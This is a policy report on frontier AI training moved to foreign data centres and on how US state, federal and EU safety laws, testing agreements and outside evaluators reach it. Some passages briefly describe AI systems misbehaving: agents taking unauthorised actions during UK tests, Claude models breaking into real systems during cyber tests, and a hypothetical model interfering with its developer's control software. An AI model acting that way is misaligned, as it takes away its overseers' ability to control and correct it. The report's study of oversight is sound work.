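A cluster that officially does only inference may still help to train a frontier model, mainly because reinforcement learning involves inference. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model after it has learned from existing text. The model attempts a task many times, such as fixing a bug in a program. A test or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and only the weight adjustment is training in the narrow sense.

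A rough calculation shows that inference can be most of the work. During inference, a model performs about two operations per parameter to write one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training software performs about six per parameter to learn from one. If the developer trains on every attempt the model writes, inference takes two of every eight operations, or 25 percent. If the model writes ten attempts for each one the developer trains on, inference takes 20 of every 26 operations, or 77 percent.

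In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate a model's attempts at tasks don't have to be near the chips that adjust its weights. One site can send back text and scores and occasionally receive an updated copy of the weights. In ordinary training, by contrast, the chips exchange results at every step and need very fast connections. An American company could therefore adjust the weights in Texas while chips in Abu Dhabi generated most of the attempts. It could also use a finished model in Abu Dhabi to produce training material for the next one.

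Automated research makes inference even harder to separate from training. AI agents can write code, start experiments and analyse the results. Every step an agent takes is inference, but the work produces a better model, so Brookings counts inference for research as part of frontier development.

Forecasts of a shift towards inference are only mildly reassuring about oversight. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency, which wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had shifted decisively from training to inference, and the consulting firm McKinsey, which projected that inference would overtake training in 2027. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI were less sure, because high demand may also lead developers to train larger models. Growth in inference matters little for the oversight of training if it comes from chatbots and office software, but if it comes from reinforcement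 learning and research agents, a growing share of development could move to sites that governments treat as ordinary cloud services. The host state could not tell these uses apart from electricity meter readings, and a site's operator might not know which kind of work its customer was running.

### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

The clearest case of large-scale offshore training so far involves Chinese developers. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, the companies had steadily moved work abroad since April 2025, when Washington tightened controls on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The Financial Times relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the projects, who said that at least parts of the large training runs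 took place abroad.

The companies rented the chips because American rules made them hard to own. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even those outside China. But a Malaysian or Singaporean operator could buy the chips and sell computing time on them to a Chinese customer. The chips never entered China, and the operator remained their legal owner. The AI Diffusion Framework would have restricted such rentals if it had taken effect.

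The Chinese business magazine *Caijing* (2026) describes the result as training abroad and running inference at home. Training needed the best Nvidia chips, while Chinese chips were often good enough to serve users. The magazine noted in August 2026 that renting was mostly legal. A company would break American rules if it rented without a licence while on a sanctions or export blacklist, hid its identity behind a shell company, or smuggled the chips into China. Partly because of this demand, contracted data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts.

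Smaller Chinese developers seem to have done the same. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused the start-up Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and said it had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). Three sources confirmed to The Information that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia's most advanced chips. According to Cornelißen, The Information also reported that chips abroad were crucial to K3's development. Moonshot reportedly serves the finished model on H20s (Tom's Hardware, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

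The practice lasted until the United States used its control over the chips to restrict it. Since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will give Chinese companies more than the 12 million TPP described above. A developer with only 330 B200s would need nearly ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Within two weeks Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next model, Moonshot was warning that the gap between its major releases could double to more than a year, and Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Nvidia also told partners it would temporarily suspend server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, according to an industry source cited in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center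 Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The delays are good evidence that offshore training had mattered, because the rule would have had little effect on developers who made only minor use of foreign clusters.

Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad to avoid chip controls, not safety law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped them with a rule meant to keep companies from getting around those controls by remote access. The announcement by BIS (2026) contains nothing about testing models or reporting their risks. China's rules for public AI services still applied to whatever the companies offered in China, wherever they had trained it.

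The case shows that a developer can do a large part of its training on computers in another country, and that operators will sell it the computing power. It is weaker evidence that other developers would want to. The Chinese companies faced a ban on the best chips, which threatened their place in the industry. An American developer that had to test its models and report the results would face a much smaller burden, and would have little reason to move a multibillion-dollar programme to avoid it. A law that stopped its largest training runs altogether would give it a motive much closer to that of the Chinese companies.

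## Which safety laws follow a developer abroad?

A San Francisco company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi has the same duties under California's and the EU's AI laws as if it trained in Texas, because neither law depends on where the chips are. The EU can regulate an Emirati company that trains in Abu Dhabi only if the company offers the model in Europe, and California would struggle to collect a fine from it. Both companies have fewer duties if they never release the model, and for an American developer, whether it releases the model matters more than where the chips are.

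### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

International law lets a state regulate conduct to which it has a recognised connection. Territory is the least disputed connection, so the UAE can regulate any training run in Abu Dhabi, whoever carries it out. Nationality is another, and it is the basis on which the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world. Nationality works less well for subsidiaries, since a company that OpenAI set up under Emirati law would be Emirati even if OpenAI owned all of it. Congress can still extend a law to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as it did with its Iran sanctions in 2012.

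Some states also claim authority over foreign conduct that has substantial effects at home. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, an American appeals court applied US antitrust law to a cartel that foreign aluminium producers had formed abroad to limit supplies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. This approach suits AI in principle, because a dangerous model can do harm far from where its developer trained it. But other states often contest such claims, and a harm that has not happened yet is a weak basis for jurisdiction in court.

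Finally, a state can set conditions for selling to its residents, including conditions on how the seller made the product. A foreign company can avoid these conditions by staying out of the market, but few leading developers would want to stay out of the EU's.

It is easier for a state to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. California could write a rule about training in Abu Dhabi, but it could not send officials to inspect the data centre or shut it down. To enforce the rule, it would need people or assets within its own reach, or help from the UAE.

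American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia said that deception at its Florida subsidiary had misled them. The Supreme Court held that American securities law did not apply, despite the alleged deception in Florida, because the law regulated share dealing in the United States. California's courts apply a similar presumption to state laws. Whether a safety law applies to a developer's work abroad could therefore depend on which conduct the law regulates. A company publishes its safety policy from its headquarters, but training is harder to locate, because the chips may be in Abu Dhabi while the engineers who start and steer the run are in San Francisco.

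### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a "person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not mention where the chips are, who owns them or where the developer has its headquarters. If OpenAI trained such a model at Stargate UAE, the law would cover it as the developer, even if G42 owns the chips. The word "initiated" also makes it harder for a Californian company to avoid the law by having an Emirati subsidiary carry out the run.

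The 10^26 count includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work between countries. If it used 7 × 10^25 operations in Texas and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning in Abu Dhabi, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would be over the threshold.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state within 15 days. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident of certain kinds. It must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Both open release of the weights and a paid service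 count as deployment.

The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a new Gulf developer that belonged to a large group could qualify as a large developer even if it had no sales of its own.

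None of these duties under SB 53 applies to a training run as such. A developer does not have to tell California that a run has begun, and the law gives California no power to stop one. A Californian company could therefore escape little of SB 53 by moving its training to Abu Dhabi.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53 but applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

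The Act applies to a model that New Yorkers can use, wherever it was trained. Its territorial limit matters for models that a company does not release. If engineers in a New York office helped build such a model, the words "in part" probably bring it under the Act. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that engineers only query from New York while the chips run in Abu Dhabi, because it does not define "operating".

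The Act is stricter than California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. If the developer is privately held, the statement must list every owner with a stake of 5 percent or more, which could give New York a record of Gulf funds' larger stakes in American developers. But the Act's definition of a "person" seems to exclude governments. Humain would count because it is a company, even though it is state-owned, but a government research institute, such as the one in Abu Dhabi that develops the Falcon models, could argue that it does not count.

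MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the territorial limit could protect New York's law from challenges under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that American courts use to strike down state laws that unduly burden trade between states or with other countries. California's law has no such limit, but the state has a helpful precedent from 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld its ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, regardless of where the pigs were raised.

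Courts are stricter when a state law touches foreign relations. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, because the law interfered with the president's diplomacy. A developer could cite that case if the federal government complained that state rules were obstructing its AI agreement with the UAE. The argument looks weak at present, since SB 53 requires the same documents wherever a company trains its models.

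### The EU AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer has its headquarters. This can include a free model if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission the power to fine their developers from August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

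The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which triggers the Act's heavier safety duties. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. They plan large runs well ahead, so the two weeks should often start before training does. If a developer waited until two weeks after crossing 10^25 FLOP, a run on the first phase of Stargate UAE could have reached 10^26 by the time the Commission heard about it.

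A developer could also say that it had not yet decided whether to sell the model in Europe. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, and regulators in Brussels would find it hard to prove that a company in Abu Dhabi had already decided to sell in Europe.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models, centred on developers implementing and publishing safety frameworks. Such rules work fairly well for training abroad because a company can write and send the documents from anywhere. Rules that depend on access to the machines or the power to halt a training run are much harder to apply to a data centre in another country.

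### Federal proposals and pre-emption

Congress has not passed a frontier safety law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what triggers the government's power, which largely determines how well each would cover training abroad.

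Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A model released in the United States would presumably need approval even if it was trained in Abu Dhabi. But the requirement would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and it is unclear whether it would cover one released only in other countries.

The SAFE AI Act has the widest reach on paper. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the discussion draft in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI, the US safety institute, could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which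 include training compute. If a compute limit counted only chips in the United States, a developer could train up to the limit at home and finish the run in Abu Dhabi.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. In the July version, the heavier duties depended on a company's finances, and the top tier began at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in relevant spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A financial test suits foreign training, provided that spending abroad counts too. The July version would also have let the government suspend a model's development and deployment, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains.

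Hashim and colleagues do not discuss training abroad, and whether any of the three proposals would cover it depends on the definitions. Under the presumption in *Morrison*, if a federal law regulated "training" without saying where, a developer with chips in Abu Dhabi could plausibly argue that the law did not apply there. Congress could remove most of the doubt with one sentence extending the duties to American developers, and companies they control, wherever they train or run a model.

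Pre-emption could make this problem worse. Federal law can override SB 53, and several drafts in 2026 would have done so. The bipartisan House draft of June proposed three years of pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would still have displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By October that draft seemed far from a deal, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

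None of the three current proposals pre-empts stronger state laws. If a later version did, and Congress did not extend it to foreign training, US law could cover less training abroad than it does now. The federal law would replace a state law that has no territorial limit, and courts presume that federal laws apply only within the United States.

For now, the federal government oversees frontier AI largely without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, in which developers seek approval before release. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because this system is informal, it has no scope clause defining which developers it covers. It works as long as a company wants something from the government. American developers do wherever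 they train, and Emirati developers do mainly because they need chips.

### Four cases

The table shows how the three enacted laws apply to four cases. In each case, the model's training compute is above 10^26 FLOP and the developer counts as large. The New York column describes the law as it will stand from January 2027.

| Case | California | New York | EU | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Californian developer trains in Abu Dhabi and sells the model worldwide | All duties | All duties, because New Yorkers use the model | All duties | Strong: its staff and assets are in the United States, and it earns money in the EU |
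| An Emirati developer rents a cluster in Abu Dhabi from an American operator | Covered by the wording, but a court might require sales in California | Only if it offers, runs or partly builds the model in New York | Only if it offers the model in the EU | Depends on its sales and assets abroad; none of the laws puts safety duties on the operator |
| An Emirati developer trains on its own cluster and releases the weights openly | Release counts as deployment, but authority over the developer is doubtful | Arguable, if New Yorkers can download the weights | All duties, if the release is commercial | Weak: nobody can recall the copies |
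| A developer trains abroad and uses the model only internally | Framework, incident reports and confidential summaries, but no transparency report | Only if it partly builds or runs the model in New York | Probably none | Fair against a Californian company, very weak against an Emirati one |

In the second case, US authorities can reach the American operator most easily, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers. An American court could order the operator to hand over records, but someone would first have to know about a training run worth investigating. Whether operators must identify such customers, and what the US government can demand of operators through chip licences, are separate questions from safety law.

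The location of the cluster makes a large difference for a foreign developer. An Emirati developer that sold only to customers in the Gulf could probably ignore all three laws. If it rented the same number of chips in Texas instead, the United States would have authority over the machines and, if Congress had given it the power, could seize evidence or halt the run by court order.

Developers usually publish open weights on Hugging Face, a platform run by a New York company, so New York could argue that a developer who posts them there has deployed the model partly in the state. But the RAISE Act penalises developers, not platforms, and users around the world could copy the files within hours. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement might let the government keep an unapproved model off American platforms, but the government could not stop a company in Abu Dhabi from posting the weights elsewhere.

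The EU Act exempts some open models from its documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. A developer might try to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway takes on the developer's duties. That gives the Commission a company in Europe to regulate, although this company may know little about how the model was trained and cannot change decisions made in Abu Dhabi.

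### Models that never leave the company

A company might train a model and use it only to write code, run experiments and develop its successor. Such a model could still cause serious harm, for example by evading its developer's control. Both state laws include this danger in their definitions of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally, and the developer must review its assessments before it uses a model extensively in-house. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Nobody outside the company has to test the model, and the public may never learn that it exists.

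A start-up with no sales would have even fewer duties. It could raise several billion dollars, train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still fall below the $500 million revenue threshold. It would not need a framework or the summaries. It would have to report critical incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The EU AI Act probably does not cover a model that a company never places on the market, but the Act's recitals leave some doubt. Courts use the recitals to interpret the Act, though they create no duties themselves. One passage exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided that they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, however, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission could also argue that an internal model was essential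 to a product if the model had written much of the product's code. That argument would be harder to make about a model used only for research.

The same gap exists for a cluster in Texas, but training offshore removes the other ways of noticing such a model. American officials can visit a site in Texas, and neighbours, utilities and local reporters watch what happens there. In Abu Dhabi, the host state and the operator hold much of that knowledge. Of the three federal proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require government testing before internal use. It would also take the longest to help, since most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

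### Enforcing the duties

California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53 against a Californian company in a local court. Employees who assess or manage critical safety risks may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for doing so. An engineer in San Francisco who saw a training run in Abu Dhabi go wrong could therefore be a better source of information than any inspector. Engineers at a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi could be less sure of that protection.

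The state penalties are small, however. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer failed to send four quarterly summaries and courts treated each as a separate violation, it would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. By comparison, Heim and Koessler estimated that the chip time for one run at the 10^26 threshold would cost $70 million. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could owe up to $600 million. The EU can also order a developer to withdraw a model from its market, which could cost a company with many European customers more than the fine.

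California would have difficulty enforcing its safety law against an Emirati developer. A state court has authority over a foreign company only if the company has sufficient ties to the state, and posting weights that Californians can download may not be enough. Emirati courts would be unlikely to enforce a Californian penalty, because courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. California could seize the developer's assets in the United States, but not normally those of a sister company, such as an Emirati fund with a stake in an American data centre. A state-owned developer might also claim sovereign immunity, though American law denies it for much commercial activity.

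In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits federal courts' authority over foreign defendants less tightly than it limits state courts' authority. The case concerned terrorism, but it suggests that a federal safety law could bring a foreign developer into an American court more easily than California's SB 53 can. To enforce a judgment, the court would still have to find assets to seize.

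Location therefore makes almost no difference to an American developer's duties under today's laws, which mostly require documents. It would matter more if Congress gave officials the power to stop a training run. An American court could order a developer's executives to halt training in Abu Dhabi, and their engineers could probably do it remotely from San Francisco. But if the company refused, American officials could not cut the power themselves, as they could in Texas. The operator could also face a contrary order from the UAE, and would then have to disobey one of the two governments.

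## What would safety institutes and evaluators lose?

Safety institutes now test models remotely and with the developer's consent, so an American developer could train in Abu Dhabi without disrupting much of their work. Governments would lose more if they later wanted officials to inspect clusters or shut them down, because those powers depend on the clusters being in their territory. They would lose most with an Emirati developer, whose staff and records would be out of their reach too.

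### The testing agreements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with at least five developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI can test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

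No statute requires a developer to sign a testing agreement with CAISI. CAISI's role comes from directives of the Commerce Secretary, according to the official announcement in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A later secretary could narrow that role.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is in a similar position. The British technology ministry's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* gives AISI priority technical access to the company's frontier models for 36 months, but the agreement is "voluntary, not legally binding". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the signatory is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Anthropic and OpenAI also work with both institutes voluntarily, as Whittaker noted in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*.

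The US government has a second, more secretive arrangement under an executive order of June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies measure models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to their first trusted partners. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the administration settled the details in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had still not published them in September.

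All of these arrangements give officials access to models, and none requires the chips to be nearby. AISI already tests American models from Britain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, in the summer of 2026, of Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on its general releases. The tester sends the model a task, lets it use software tools, and records what it does, and can do this whether the model is running in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

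If an institute preferred to test a copy closer to home, the developer could send one. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes. The transfer would take less than an hour over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

A more serious weakness of voluntary testing is that the institute sees only the models a developer chooses to submit. Britain may change this. After AI agents took unauthorised actions during AISI's tests, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

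### Which functions depend on location

The table compares two developers that train in Abu Dhabi. One is an American company headquartered in California, and the other is an Emirati company with all its staff in the UAE.

| Function | What it depends on | American developer | Emirati developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer's consent and a network connection | Unchanged | Only if the developer agrees |
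| Review of internal documents and logs by invited evaluators | The developer's consent | Almost unchanged | Only if the developer agrees |
| Compelled access to logs | A court's power over whoever controls them | Possible, but host-state law may conflict | Very difficult unless the company does business in the United States |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Where staff live and work | Good in California, doubtful in Abu Dhabi | Depends on Emirati law |
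| Court order to stop a run | Executives or assets within the court's reach | Works if the company obeys | Little effect |
| Inspection of the site | The host state's permission | Needs Emirati consent | Needs Emirati consent |
| Cutting the power | Control of the site | Needs the operator or the host state | Needs the operator or the host state |

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over its logs, but an American court can, even if the logs are abroad. In the early 1980s a federal grand jury in Florida demanded records that the Bank of Nova Scotia held in the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted their release. The bank was Canadian but had a branch in Miami. An American court fined it $25,000 for each day of delay, for a total of $1.825 million. A developer headquartered in San Francisco would find it even harder to refuse such an order.

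But the court can demand only records that the company controls. The developer has the training logs, while the operator has records of how much power the cluster drew and which customer used which chips. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, so American courts could probably obtain both kinds of record there. If G42 operated a cluster itself, the courts might get only the developer's records.

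Whistleblower protection is more closely tied to where people work. In *Liu v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an American law protecting financial whistleblowers did not cover a Taiwanese compliance officer who had reported suspected bribery at Siemens' Chinese subsidiary. An engineer at a developer's Abu Dhabi subsidiary could likewise be left unprotected by an AI law that did not mention foreign staff. Most foreign workers in the UAE also need an employer to sponsor their residence, so an engineer who lost the job might soon have to leave the country.

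Neither CAISI nor AISI has a legal right to inspect data centres even at home, so they would lose no inspection power if developers trained abroad. Inspections might matter far more under a future treaty. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and measure its electricity use, but would need the logs to find out what the chips were doing.

Location could matter most in an emergency. If a model interfered with its developer's control software, engineers in San Francisco might be unable to stop the run remotely, and someone at the site, under Emirati authority, would have to cut the power. Saved copies of the weights would remain on disks in Abu Dhabi after the run stopped, and anyone with access to the disks and the training software could restart it.

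### What evaluators see at home

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, depends on developers' consent even when it works with American companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the AI agents they use internally. Any of them could withdraw from the study or remove non-public information from the report.

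In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the company's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

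Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they had much less confidence in the company's evidence. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could not have known this, even though the company, its staff and its evaluators were all in the United States.

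METR got much better access for its next review. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

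The public still saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on redacted material. A foreign safety institute relying on the report would have to trust METR's judgement.

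Another case suggests that outside evaluators can help even when the company does the searching. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while gathering material for the evaluator METR, the company discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan of these flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An inspector at the data centre would have been very unlikely to find any of these cases. Evaluators need the developer's logs, which the developer can read from anywhere unless the host state stops it.

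### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

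Anthropic has begun to carry out Amodei's proposal. Six METR employees now work in its offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

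Access of this kind could extend to a foreign cluster without much extra effort. If Anthropic's engineers in San Francisco could monitor a run in Abu Dhabi remotely, evaluators with the same permissions could too. Evaluators would find it harder if a foreign subsidiary ran the project on separate systems, or if they needed the operator's records. A developer could address both problems in advance by promising access to every cluster it uses and every company it controls, and by including the same terms in its contracts with operators.

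Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that Anthropic cannot share publicly. An evaluator such as METR might therefore know that a large training run was under way in Abu Dhabi but be unable to tell anyone outside the company.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too socially close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that the company can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious for training abroad, because a developer could end evaluators' access just when a project became controversial. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot dismiss them.

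Banking also shows how supervision can fail across borders. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its legal home in Luxembourg, ran much of its business from London and by 1990 belonged mainly to Abu Dhabi's government and ruling family. No single regulator oversaw the whole bank, and it hid an enormous fraud until regulators closed it in 1991. The following year, the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, agreed that one home authority should supervise each international bank's worldwide business. They also agreed that this authority should have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices, and frontier AI has no equivalent agreement.

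### The headquarters argument

The best reply to the worry about oversight is that training abroad changes little besides the location of the chips. An engineer in San Francisco uses much the same tools to start a run in Abu Dhabi as in Texas. The training code stays in the company's own systems, and the cluster sends back error rates, test results and saved copies of the model. Executives at headquarters decide whether to continue the run, which safety tests to require and when to release the model. Evaluators working there can read the records and question the people responsible. Almost everything METR has examined so far was evidence of this kind.

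This argument is persuasive for American developers as they work now. It would be weaker if a developer moved a research team to Abu Dhabi along with the chips, since the team could keep its own code and make its own decisions. Automation could also weaken it, even if no staff moved. If AI agents in Abu Dhabi planned and ran most of the experiments, people in San Francisco might know only the results. Evaluators would then depend on the agents' logs, which could be too large to copy routinely to the United States, and the host state could restrict access to them.

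The reply fails completely when the developer, the operator and the staff are all in the host state, because evaluators then have no US headquarters to work with. Any early access would depend on the developer's goodwill or its need for chips.

Foreign institutes could still examine what such a developer released. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, without needing the company's help. If an Emirati developer sold access to a model but kept the weights secret, an institute could probably test it as a paying customer, though only with the safeguards switched on. An institute could not test a model that the developer kept for its own use.

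## What can the United States require through chips and operators?

An Emirati developer with no American staff or customers would still need American chips, and might rent them from an American operator. The United States could use either connection to demand safety testing. The conditions it has published so far mainly aim to keep the chips and their computing power from China, and none concerns safety testing. Since July 2026 the largest buyers in the UAE haven't needed a licence, so American officials have fewer chances to set conditions.

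### How export controls reach a foreign data centre

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, regulates exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. If G42 sold controlled chips to an unapproved company in Dubai, the sale could break American law even though the chips never left the UAE.

Most advanced Nvidia chips come from factories in Taiwan and may never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule still covers them because it applies American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS widened the rule in January 2025 to cover the main class of AI chips wherever they are made, according to the law firm Covington.

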